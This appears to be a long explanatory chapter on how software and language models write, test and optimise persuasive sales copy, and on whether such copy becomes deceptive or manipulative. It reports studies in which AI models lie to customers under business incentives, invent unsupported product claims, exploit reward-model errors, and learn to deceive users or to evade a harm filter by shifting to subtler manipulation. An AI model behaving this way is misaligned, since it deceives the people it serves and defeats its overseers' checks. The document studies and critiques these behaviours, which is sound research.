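The results on education may conflict because of the products tested, since an unfamiliar investment could confuse graduates as easily as anyone else. Sample size may also explain the conflict. Detecting a difference in a pattern's effect between two equal-sized groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, and about sixteen times as many if the difference is half that size. An experiment that detects a pattern's average effect can therefore easily be too small to show whom the pattern affects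 most.

Circumstances can matter as much as personal characteristics. Bogliacino and colleagues rewarded some participants for choosing quickly and paid others to explain their choice. Those in a hurry made many more inconsistent choices even without a dark pattern, and dark patterns added to the errors. A well-educated customer booking a train ticket two minutes before departure may be more vulnerable than a less educated one with all evening to read the terms.

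## How software writes and tests persuasive wording

A researcher tests a phrase to learn what it does to people. A company usually just wants to use whichever phrase works best, so for a company each test is one turn of a loop:

1. Write several versions of the text.
2. Show them to different people.
3. Record who clicks, signs up or buys.
4. Update the estimate of how well each version works.
5. Show the better versions more often, write new ones that build on them, and repeat.

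In a conventional A/B test, a copywriter supplies the versions, software divides the visitors equally between them, and a manager picks the winner at the end. A bandit algorithm replaces the manager's decision by sending more visitors to the versions that are doing better while the test is still running. Language models write the versions in place of the copywriter. When such a model is trained on past results, the next versions it writes reflect what earlier readers clicked.

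Soon after the surge of AI tools in 2023, Brignull noted in Deceptive Design's *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns* that Facebook and Google already let advertisers upload several advertisements and have software select the one with the most clicks, though a person still had to write them. He imagined a system that would take a broad brief, write its own copy, publish its own pages and keep testing indefinitely.

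### Three subject lines and a bandit

The name "bandit" comes from slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds must divide coins between finding out which pays best and playing the best one so far. Thompson sampling is a common way to strike that balance. For each version, the software keeps a beta distribution, a curve showing which click rates are plausible given the results so far. *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026), which applies the method to AI-written headlines, sets the curve's two parameters as

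α = 1 + clicks, β = 1 + views − clicks

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains that the curve's average is α/(α + β) and that the curve narrows as the counts grow. For each new person, the software draws one random click rate from each curve and shows the version with the highest draw. Over many people, each version's share of the traffic matches the probability that it is the best.

Suppose a shop sends emails in batches of 3,000. It splits the first batch equally among three subject lines, then uses Thompson sampling to set each line's share of later batches.

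| Subject line | Clicks in first batch | Share of second batch | Clicks in second batch | Total so far | Share of third batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "New boots are in" | 30 of 1,000 | 2% | 2 of 60 | 32 of 1,060 (3.0%) | 2% |
| B: "Boots for wet weather" | 40 of 1,000 | 28% | 34 of 840 | 74 of 1,840 (4.0%) | 41% |
| C: "Boots for every walk" | 45 of 1,000 | 70% | 84 of 2,100 | 129 of 3,100 (4.2%) | 57% |

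After the first batch, C has α = 46 and β = 956, for an average of 4.6%. B's average is 4.1%, but the two curves overlap enough that B still has a 28% chance of being better. A gets almost no traffic. C does worse in the second batch, so some traffic moves back to B.

The bandit does better than an equal split because fewer people see the weak version. If A's true click rate is 3% and the others' is 4%, sending A to 60 people instead of 1,000 gains the shop about nine clicks per batch. That matters little to a small shop, but a company that sends millions of emails would notice it.

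### Why the winner looks better than it is

C seemed to beat B by 12.5% after the first batch, but its lead was about 3% after the second. Such shrinkage is normal because the highest score is likely to reflect luck as well as quality, and the luck doesn't carry over to new readers.

The more versions a company tests, the more chance can inflate the best result. If a company tests 50 subject lines on 1,000 people each, and every one has a true click rate of exactly 4%, the best will typically score about 5.4% by chance. The company could then report a 35% improvement over the average even though the wording made no difference. With 30,400 people per version, the false gain would shrink to about 6%.

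A company can get an unbiased figure by retesting the winning version against the original on new people. Anyone judging a claim that "AI-optimised copy raised clicks by 35%" should ask how many versions the company tried and whether the figure comes from the test that picked the winner.

### A model trained on clicks

The largest published experiment on training a model to write more effective advertisements comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) studied a tool that suggests variations on an advertiser's text. The first version, released in November 2023, used a language model that imitated curated examples. The researchers wanted one that learned instead from how ads performed.

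They started with old tests in which advertisers had run several human-written texts with the same picture, title and audience. From these they built about 7 million pairs of texts, each marked with the one that had the higher click rate. They used the pairs to train a reward model, a program that gives any text a score, r. The difference between two scores gives the probability that the first text would get the higher click rate:

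P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the reward model gives two texts equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the better one, and a one-point lead raises a text's chance to 73%. On pairs it had not seen, the model picked the better text only about 57% of the time, which shows how hard it is to predict clicks from words alone.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce higher-scoring output, and called the result AdLlama. When they trained it for too long, the scores kept rising but the text became repetitive or irrelevant, because the model had learned to exploit errors in the scoring. They chose an earlier version using a second reward model and some human ratings.

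From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an improved imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers given AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Both groups had an AI tool, so the experiment doesn't show how AI-written text compares with human copy. It also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, which gave Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from and may account for part of the gain. Advertisers could also edit or reject every suggestion.

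Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, which they acknowledge are a stand-in for purchases, because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. They did not measure whether readers understood the offers, whether the advertisements were accurate or whether buyers later complained. The loop also ran only once, because the model learned from old advertisements and not from the results of the ones it wrote.

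### Fifty versions of one email

A later experiment at Meta, reported in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026), compared AI-written versions of a promotional email with ten written by people. A language model wrote five alternatives to a human version, a second model trained on past A/B tests ranked them, and the first model used the ranking to write five more. The researchers repeated this many times and, after human review, had 40 AI versions to test alongside the ten human ones. They then used Thompson sampling to divide 5.1 million recipients among the 50 versions.

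The six best versions were all AI-written, and the best had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human version's. In two smaller experiments, on a push notification and another email, the gaps were 46.7% and 36.2%. The researchers did not report purchases.

These are large effects by the standards of commercial testing, and with so many recipients, luck is unlikely to explain most of them. But the AI wrote 40 versions and the copywriters wrote ten. Only 22 of the 50 versions beat the human average, and at least two of those were human-written, so at least half of the AI versions did no better than the human average. The AI's advantage came from producing many varied versions, a few of them very good, and from a test large enough to find those few. That is still a real advantage for a company, since copywriters would charge far more to write 40 more versions.

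### How widely advertisers can use it

The largest advertising platforms now include AI writing in their standard tools. Google's *About text customization in Search campaigns* describes a setting that writes extra headlines and descriptions from an advertiser's website, existing ads and keywords. Advertisers must opt in to a package called AI Max to use it. For campaigns that run across all of Google's advertising space, *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns* says the software takes text from the advertiser's pages and shows it when it predicts better performance. Google's *How to build a Performance Max asset group using generative AI* says advertisers setting up such a campaign can also have a language model write headlines and descriptions, then review them and discard any they dislike.

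Meta also introduced more text-generation and testing tools in June 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026), published the same month, describes a system in which advertisers need to supply only context and guidance. By October Meta was testing features that give advertisers insights into their creative material (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*).

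Advertisers took up AI text tools quickly. About 26% of those in the 2024 Meta experiment had created an advertisement with AI-generated text within three months of the first tool appearing.

Most of what Brignull imagined in 2023 therefore exists in some form, although people still approve the text in many of these systems. That approval may be a weak check when the software produces dozens of headlines at a time. Google tells advertisers to make sure their websites are accurate and not misleading, which helps because the software draws on them. But the software can still write a misleading headline from an accurate page, for example by shortening "$5 for the first month, then $30" to "Only $5".

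### Writing is cheap, but testing is not

A language model can write 100 versions of a sales page's headline in about a minute at almost no cost, but testing them takes much longer. At 30,400 people per version, as in the earlier sample-size example, the test would need about 3 million people. That would take three months for a shop with a million visitors a month and more than 120 years for a shop with 2,000. Even then, if none of the versions had any effect, two or three would probably look significantly better than the original by chance.

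Lee and colleagues ran simulations based on their email results and found that Thompson sampling, a bandit method, was no better than an equal split at finding a version that beat the best human one. It did not shorten the test, but with 100,000 emails it cut the opens lost to weaker versions by about 65%.

The limit matters much less when effects are large and the action is common. In the same simulations, about 10,000 emails in total were enough to find a winner among 40 versions. The sample-size rule similarly requires only about 320 people per version to detect a rise in open rate from 20% to 29%. Companies therefore have a practical reason to optimise opens and clicks even when their goal is purchases.

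Small sellers can also benefit from tests run on other advertisers' traffic. An advertiser with 2,000 visitors could never run the tests behind AdLlama, but it could use the finished model, which was trained on millions of comparisons across Meta's platform. Wording that works for advertisers in general may not work for a particular shop, and the shop still can't measure the difference. Even so, sellers who previously had no way to optimise their wording can now do so without running their own tests.

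### Can simulated customers replace real ones?

Simulated customers would remove the limit if they responded as real people do. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) gives an example. A language model receives a customer's profile, such as a 35-year-old frequent shopper who likes electronics, and a banner reading either "Free shipping on orders $25+" or "Members save 20% today". It then predicts whether that customer would click. Repeating this for many profiles produces a simulated A/B test.

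Researchers at Amazon and Shopify have compared such predictions with real results. In *SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026), simulated shoppers browsed online shops before and after a redesign. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026), simulated shoppers compared pictures of two designs.

| Study | Real results to predict | Direction correct | Main reason for caution |
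|---|---|---|---|
| Castelo and colleagues | Items added to baskets in 20 shops | 69% | The shops changed their whole design at once, and the comparison was before and after, not randomised |
| Hut and Masoero | Clicks in 67 marketing tests | 70% | Predicting an improvement every time would have scored 57% |
| Benomar and colleagues | Clicks and subscriptions in 40 marketing tests | 75% for clicks, 80% for subscriptions | The researchers had removed tests with unclear results |

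Hut and Masoero concluded that their simulator's score of about 70% was not clear evidence of predictive ability. Most of the real effects were so small that repeating the same experiment would have given the same direction only about 69% of the time. The simulator also tended to predict improvements, and most of the real results were improvements, so it could score well without any information about a particular banner.

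The simulated customers also responded to changes in wording and design much more strongly than real customers did. Hut and Masoero greatly reduced this error in 16 tests by first checking the simulator against the real customers' earlier behaviour. That correction requires detailed customer records, which a new or small seller doesn't have.

Benomar and colleagues got their best results by having each simulated customer rate both designs side by side. When the customers rated the designs separately, accuracy fell to 40% for clicks and 45% for subscriptions, both worse than chance. The researchers compared four question formats on the same 40 tests and reported the best one, so its score is probably inflated, as a winning subject line's is.

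Predictions for wording alone have similar problems. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) used GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, to predict click rates for headlines from the news site Upworthy. In the real tests, phrasing headlines as questions lowered the click rate by about 0.12 percentage points. The model also predicted a fall, but of only 0.045 points. Newer models may well do better, but no model can reliably predict a test result that is mostly noise.

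A prediction can still help a company decide what to test. In the 50-version email experiment, the version that the ranking model placed first finished 43rd, so a company that sent it without testing would have done worse than its copywriters' average. But the model's top 30 included five of the six versions that beat the best human one. Dropping the bottom 20 would therefore have saved some traffic and lost only one of those six, while testing only the top ten would have missed them all.

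Simulation therefore lowers the cost of testing, but companies still need to test on real people. It seems best suited to large companies, which have past experiments to train it on and enough traffic to check its predictions.

### What the score leaves out

AdLlama's training objective combined the reward model's score with penalties for length and for drifting too far from the earlier imitation model. The drift penalty may keep the text fairly conventional, but nothing in the objective depends on whether a claim is true, so training favours a false claim if it attracts more clicks.

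Measuring sales instead of clicks would detect some deception. A subject line such as "Problem with your order" may get many opens but few purchases, since readers discover the trick before paying. *RELATE* (2026), a system for writing advertisements, includes conversion rate in its reward along with quality and diversity. But measuring sales can't detect a false impression that lasts until after payment, such as when a customer overlooks that a free trial will renew.

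In the earlier example of two subscription pages, the reworded page sold 2,240 subscriptions and the neutral page sold 2,000. However, only 1,700 of the reworded page's buyers knew about the renewal, compared with 1,900 of the neutral page's. Software that counts sales would choose the reworded page. Refunds might not change that, because the page would still have 2,040 sales if 200 of the unaware buyers got their money back. The software would choose the neutral page if it counted informed buyers instead, but the company would have to survey its customers to get that number.

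Clicks arrive within minutes, but refund requests for a 30-day trial arrive at least a month later. By then, a bandit algorithm may have sent nearly all the traffic to the misleading page, and a model trained on the results may have started to imitate its wording.

Brignull compared this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues its only goal, making paperclips, however much it harms humanity. He argued that replacing the paperclip with "pay per click" makes the idea much more realistic. He considered deceptive patterns inevitable if such a system had no ethical or legal limits, because they are common, easy to build and usually get more clicks than honest designs. The logic alone doesn't support so strong a prediction, because an objective that doesn't penalise deception will reward it only where it works better than the honest alternatives the software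 has tried. Experiments are needed to show whether real systems drift towards deception.

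## Whether AI-written sales text becomes deceptive

AI-written sales text can become deceptive in three ways. A seller can ask a model for a misleading page. A model can write one unasked, because it learned from web pages that use countdown clocks and pre-ticked boxes. Or a company can train a model on clicks or sales until it writes whatever sells, true or not. These causes need different remedies. For example, teaching a model to refuse dishonest requests does little to stop it writing misleading pages in response to innocent ones.

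### When the seller asks for it

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, tested 18 models as customer-service agents in eight areas, including subscription cancellation. They first checked that each model knew what the company owed the customer. In one version of the test, they gave the model a private business goal that favoured denying the claim. In another, they told it to deny the claim and invent a reason. With only the business goal, some models rarely lied, while others lied in several areas. The explicit instruction substantially raised the rate of lying for most models.

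Deception ordered by a seller can be hard to detect from the text alone. *GAVEL* (2026) includes a test in which a model had instructions to promote a medical service while pretending to give unbiased advice. GPT-4, acting as a filter, caught only 24% of 250 such texts. A monitor that tracked the model's internal activity caught 73% and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, but using such a monitor requires access to that activity. GPT-4 is now old, and a current model may do better. But biased advice can consist entirely of true sentences, which leaves any reader with little evidence of the bias.

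Developers can also restrict what their customers do with a model. El and Zou (2025) report in *Moloch's Bargain* that OpenAI's training service rejected election speeches as training data for GPT-4o mini but accepted sales pitches and social media posts. They conclude that safeguards for selling are weaker. However, their sales task asked for pitches that stayed true to the product description, so OpenAI's acceptance doesn't show that it allows deceptive marketing. A rule against deceptive marketing would be hard to enforce anyway, because the developer can't check the stock of a shop that advertises "Only 2 left".

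### Pages that nobody asked to be deceptive

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, ran an early test of what ChatGPT produces when users don't ask for deception. They had 20 people use it to build web pages for an invented shoe shop. Participants first asked for a working page, then asked twice for changes that would increase sales or newsletter sign-ups. They had to use neutral terms, such as "we need to get more people to buy our product", and leave the design to ChatGPT.

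Six of the 20 first drafts contained a deceptive design, mostly extra prominence for the shop's own shoe. After the two further requests, all 20 pages contained deceptive designs, with an average of five each. These included time limits, low-stock notices and invented customer testimonials. ChatGPT's responses contained almost no warnings. One participant got advice to handle a pre-ticked newsletter box carefully "to avoid negative reactions", and another got a suggestion to adjust the invented reviews to match real feedback "if available". Only four participants raised concerns when the researchers asked about the morality of the result.

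Some of this is due to the set-up. The shop didn't exist, so ChatGPT had no real reviews or stock figures. A real owner might have replaced the invented ones. Krauß and colleagues also counted discounts, which are ordinary persuasion if the shop honours them. The testimonials are harder to excuse, because an owner in a hurry could publish them unchanged.

*Deception at Scale*, presented at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, covers far more material. Ziwei Chen, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues had AI models write 1,296 components of shopping pages, each with its code, text and layout. The main study used 1,080 of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 15 kinds of component, such as a search panel, a deals banner and a cancellation form. The researchers also prompted the models to explain their design choices, what would make the component appear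 and what people could do with it.

Four people with backgrounds in interaction design then looked for deceptive designs, using the classification by Gray and colleagues (2024). A design counted only if at least two of them agreed. By that standard, 603 components (55.8%) had at least one deceptive design. The share ranged from 46.3% for DeepSeek-V3 to 60.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The type of component mattered much more than the model, since every deals banner had a deceptive design but only 5.6% of search panels did.

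The models produced deceptive designs without being asked to. When the prompt didn't mention anybody's interests, 52.5% of components had one. When the researchers added nine business goals, such as maximising sales and reducing abandoned baskets, the share rose to 68.3%. Any shop might give a copywriter the same goals. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested, so the exact rates are out of date.

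### What the coders counted as deceptive

The 55.8% figure includes many design choices that few customers would call deceptive. The most common fault was colour chosen to provoke a feeling, which accounted for 226 of roughly 1,060 deceptive designs. A bright red "Buy" button may attract attention without misleading anyone about the price. Prompting models for explanations may also have raised the count, because an explanation generated for a red button is likely to include a marketing reason such as urgency.

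Missing information came next, with 114 cases. Many were sign-up forms that collected an email address without a privacy policy. That would be a serious fault on a finished site, but a component is only part of a page, and a shop may link to its policy at the bottom.

Wording problems were less common. Social engineering, the family that includes urgency, scarcity and confirmshaming, made up 14% of the designs. In 47 cases the text played on fear of loss, such as a warning on a cancellation form that members who left might not get their current price back if they rejoined. The coders could not tell whether this warning was useful information or an empty threat, because the shop did not exist.

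The coders disagreed often at first, so they wrote a handbook with clearer rules. Their agreement then averaged 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is good, but it shows only that they applied the rules similarly. No customers took part, so the study can't show how many people the components would mislead.

### Training a model on sales

Unlike Meta's AdLlama study, El and Zou's measured both sales and accuracy, though only in a simulation. They asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to write persuasive pitches for electronics on Amazon while staying true to the product descriptions. Customers simulated with GPT-4o mini then chose between two pitches for each product.

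El and Zou trained models in two ways. One taught the model to imitate the pitches that most customers preferred. The other also taught it to predict the customers' comments, which might explain why a pitch worked. They then tested the models on 1,024 new products and used GPT-4o to check each pitch for misrepresentation. One trained model, for example, described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone.

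They ran the whole experiment twice, first with customers based on short biographies and then with customers based on demographic details such as age and income.

| Customers | Model | Training | Choices won against untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Llama | Preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Biographies | Llama | Pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
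| Biographies | Qwen | Preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Demographics | Llama | Preferred pitches | 58.8% | 2.4% → 2.7% |
| Demographics | Llama | Pitches and comments | 57.1% | 2.4% → 3.6% |
| Demographics | Qwen | Preferred pitches | 54.0% | 1.2% → 1.3% |
| Demographics | Qwen | Pitches and comments | 57.8% | 1.2% → 1.2% |

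The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different kinds of training, shown in the first two rows of the table. The 14.0% is a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches per 1,000. In three rounds of checking, GPT-4o flagged 18, 26 and 26 of 1,024 pitches as misleading before training, and 28, 26 and 26 afterwards, so nearly all of the increase comes from one round.

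The largest rise in misrepresentation, from 2.4% to 3.6%, is about 12 more pitches in 1,024, which could be due to chance. Misrepresentation rose at least slightly in all eight comparisons, so a small real effect is plausible. But Qwen's biggest gain in sales came with almost no extra misrepresentation, so a model can evidently learn to sell better without making more false claims.

Simulated buyers may also have different tastes from people. El and Zou tested this by showing 38 people pairs of pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which is very close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more appealing, but it doesn't show that false claims were the reason. The participants also didn't buy anything, so they couldn't return a product that didn't match its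 description.

### When the buyer can't see the truth

Training is more likely to produce deception when the people giving the reward can't tell that the model is lying. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately created this situation, training Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Over a few rounds of training, the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip.

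In another task, users asked for advice about problems such as drug use, and Williams and colleagues set up a small minority of them to reward the model for encouraging the habit. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from personal details and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Average results across all users would barely reveal the problem.

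These weren't sales tasks, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded. Still, a subscription page can create the same kind of reward if buyers overlook the renewal.

Commercial rewards don't always have this effect. Liu and colleagues also trained models with rewards that favoured the business, and found no increase in deception beyond what chance could explain. Their simulated customers could look up the company's policy and challenge a false claim, which may have reduced the reward for lying.

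### Newer models competing for buyers

Models can also exaggerate without extra training if they can see what sells. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up markets for real software tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. Each tool had an AI seller that rewrote the tool's description up to 19 times, each time after seeing all the current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. The seller was told only to get its own tool chosen more often. It also had a real sample of the tool's output, so the researchers could count the claims that the sample didn't support.

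The vendors' original descriptions contained about 0.5 unsupported claims each for the Amazon tools and none for the Instagram tools. Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash ended with 4.7 and 3.3 per description, respectively. Those running on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had at most 0.8. All the sellers had the same goal and information, so the difference came from the choice of model. But all five models added some claims about data that their tools usually failed to return.

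Exaggeration helped the worst products. When the tools had their original descriptions, buyers never chose the ones that could answer almost no questions. After Gemini rewrote all the descriptions, buyers chose those tools between a quarter and two fifths of the time. The share of Amazon questions that buyers could answer with their chosen tool fell from 89% to about 30%, roughly the same as if they had chosen at random.

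The buyers were also AI agents, and they saw only short descriptions, with no reviews or brand names. People might have been harder to fool, so the results are better evidence of what AI sellers write than of what human buyers believe.

AI merchants seem more likely to invent product features when competing products are similar. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), AI merchants selling goods from real brand catalogues rarely invented features when their product was distinctive, but did so much more often when rivals offered nearly the same thing. If a product has the same features as its rivals, a merchant can make its description stand out only by adding claims.

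### What DarkBench measures

A test of how chatbots treat their own users can look like evidence about sales copy. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, put 660 prompts to 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Three AI judges looked for six kinds of behaviour:

- favouring the developer's own products
- encouraging the user to feel attached to the chatbot
- dishonestly reinforcing the user's opinions
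- claiming to be human or to have human qualities
- producing harmful content
- changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it

On average, the judges found the behaviour in 48% of conversations. Much of this has little to do with selling, since a chatbot that claims to have feelings or helps to write misinformation may still describe a pair of headphones accurately. Changing a text's meaning is closer to copywriting, because a shop might ask a model to shorten its renewal terms. The judges found such changes in 79% of the relevant conversations, but Kran and colleagues designed the prompts to provoke them, so ordinary requests would probably produce a lower rate.

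DarkBench notes that its six categories were chosen with chatbot subscriptions in mind, and that a model built to sell other subscriptions might use confirmshaming, which the benchmark doesn't test. A model's DarkBench score is therefore weak evidence about the sales pages it would write.

### Is human copy any better?

Human copywriters exaggerate too, but most of these experiments don't compare AI with them. Krauß and colleagues compared successive ChatGPT drafts. El and Zou compared models before and after training, as did Williams and colleagues. Only *Deception at Scale* and the study by Tang and colleagues used material from human sellers.

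*Deception at Scale* compares its AI-written components with a 2019 survey of about 11,000 shopping sites by Arunesh Mathur and colleagues. Social engineering accounted for 91% of the deceptive designs on those sites but 14% of those in the components. Interface interference accounted for 5.6% on the sites and 63.2% in the components. The human designers relied more on pressure such as low-stock notices, while the models relied more on layout and colour. Isolated components leave little room for testimonials or notices about other shoppers, which may explain part of the gap.

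This comparison covers the mix of tactics, not how common they are. Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns on 11.1% of the sites, but that figure is a minimum, and the two studies used different methods and definitions. The fivefold difference between their rates is therefore not a reliable measure of how much worse the AI components are.

The comparison by Tang and colleagues comes closer to testing the claim, because it concerns the same products and checks descriptions against facts. The vendors' descriptions were slightly more accurate than those of most AI sellers and much more accurate than Gemini's. However, the vendors hadn't rewritten their text 19 times while watching their rivals' results. People with the same feedback and goal might have exaggerated too. A fairer test would give copywriters and models the same product facts and sales target, then have coders who didn't know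 who had written each page count the false claims.

### How much instructions and filters help

A one-sentence instruction sometimes greatly changes how much an AI seller exaggerates. When Tang and colleagues told the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned, their exaggeration fell to the mild level of the other models. When they instead told the sellers that revenue depended entirely on being chosen, the exaggeration got worse. A business can therefore get much closer to honest copy by asking for it, but this doesn't help when the business doesn't care enough to ask.

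Instructions to be truthful do not always work. El and Zou's models occasionally made false claims even though their prompt told them to stay true to the description. Tang and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues in which AI merchants trying to beat a rival invented features even after being told to be honest.

*Deception at Scale* tested several instructions on six kinds of component, using DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each figure in the table comes from 72 components.

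| Instruction added to the prompt | Components with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Follow usability principles, such as clear feedback | 56.9% |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative designs | 48.6% |
| Avoid six listed practices, such as hiding important information | 45.8% |
| Respect twelve human values, such as privacy and informed consent | 38.9% |

The human-values prompt did best, but the differences between prompts were not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage over no instruction runs from about −1 to 31 percentage points. Reliably detecting a true difference of 15 points would take about 170 components per prompt. The effect also differed by model. With the human-values prompt, the number of Gemini components with a deceptive design fell from 22 to 11 out of 36, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17.

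Training can help as well. Liu and colleagues found that training models to be honest significantly reduced deception when the models had a business reason to lie. But when Williams and colleagues tried to offset a reward for manipulation by adding examples of safe behaviour, this did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data.

They also had an AI judge remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking, which was harder for the judge to detect. A filter on sales copy could have a similar weakness. If it removed every page with a false countdown clock, training the model to increase sales could still favour a page whose renewal terms are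 accurate but easy to miss.

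## Whether wording fitted to one person persuades more

A company can write a few fixed texts and choose one for each group of customers. A travel company, for example, might email families about children's pools and couples about quiet hotels. It could also have a language model write a new text from each customer's profile, such as an advertisement about nightlife for someone classed as outgoing. Or it could let a chatbot adapt during a conversation, asking what spoiled the customer's last holiday and building a pitch around the answer. The chatbot needs no stored profile, because customers supply the information as they type.

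Fitting a message to a person isn't manipulative in itself. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) gives the example of offering someone with a history of burnout good reasons to take a break. It also warns that a model could pick out anxious people and frighten them into acting.

Persuasion profiling, a term associated with the researchers Maurits Kaptein and Dean Eckles, means recording which techniques work on each person. A profile might show that a customer buys when a product is popular but ignores deadlines, whatever the product is. Hypernudging, the legal scholar Karen Yeung's term, means steering people with nudges that software keeps adjusting using data about them. A hypernudge might, for example, pre-tick a box only for people who usually overlook such boxes, rather than for everybody.

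### When it pays to choose a text for each group

Choosing a text for each group raises sales only if the groups respond best to different texts. A hotel site testing two messages on families and couples, for example, would gain from this only if one message worked better for families and the other for couples.

| Message | Families who book | Couples who book | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free cancellation" | 5.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
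| "Rooms with a sea view" | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Each group's better message | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.7% |

Personalisation gains 0.2 percentage points over showing everybody the free-cancellation message. A company selling personalisation software could advertise a gain of a full percentage point by comparing personalisation with showing everybody the sea-view message instead. If couples had also preferred free cancellation, personalisation would have gained nothing.

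Fitting wording to one person may often add little. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites research suggesting that political messages tend to move different groups in broadly similar ways. It also describes a large study by Ben Tappin and colleagues in which targeting helped, but only on some issues.

Using groups also slows testing, because the hotel needs enough people in each one. A persuasion profile of a single customer is based on even less data. If a shop sends someone ten emails a year using each of five techniques, and the person opens about two in ten, one extra open makes a technique look 50% better. The software therefore has to use results from similar customers, which makes the profile less personal than it sounds. A sales quiz can supply more data about each person, but what people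 report about themselves may not predict what persuades them.

### Texts written from a profile

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies, with 1,788 people in total, of messages that AI models wrote to suit people's personalities or political values. The most realistic study used 297 people who had taken a personality test months earlier. ChatGPT wrote each of them an advertisement for a weekend in Rome, tailored to their most distinctive trait. Outgoing people read about nightlife and new friends, while people low in conscientiousness read that they could sleep in and forget about schedules. Everyone saw their tailored advertisement and a generic one, in random order.

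After seeing their first advertisement, people who had read a tailored one were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who had read an untailored one, on a scale that ran to $2,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about $230. When Matz and colleagues compared each person's answers to both advertisements, the difference was $58. Tailoring had no statistically significant effect for Nike trainers.

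Nobody paid for anything. The generic advertisements came from a one-line prompt, and nobody had tested them to find a persuasive one. The result therefore suggests that tailored advertisements can beat ordinary ones, but not that they beat the best advertisement a company could show to everybody.

Hackenburg and Margetts ran a harder test, in which GPT-4 wrote political messages of about 200 words, in real time, for thousands of people. Some people got a message based on their true profile, with up to nine attributes such as age and political affiliation. Others got one based on a false profile, or the best message GPT-4 could write without a profile. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion compared with a control group.

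| Issue | No profile | True profile | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, messages based on true profiles were no more persuasive than those written without a profile, and giving GPT-4 more attributes made no significant difference. Messages based on false profiles were only half as persuasive as those written without one. This matters because companies' profiles of consumers are often out of date or based on guesses.

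Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found a clearer benefit from personal data. In 600 short text debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, each of the 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

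Debating GPT-4 when it had facts about the participant raised the odds that the participant would agree more with their opponent afterwards by 81%, compared with debating a person who had no such facts. If 40% of people would otherwise have ended up agreeing more, that would mean about 55%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 26% to 161%. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could have been chance. Giving human debaters the facts did not make them detectably more persuasive.

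### Why the experiments disagree

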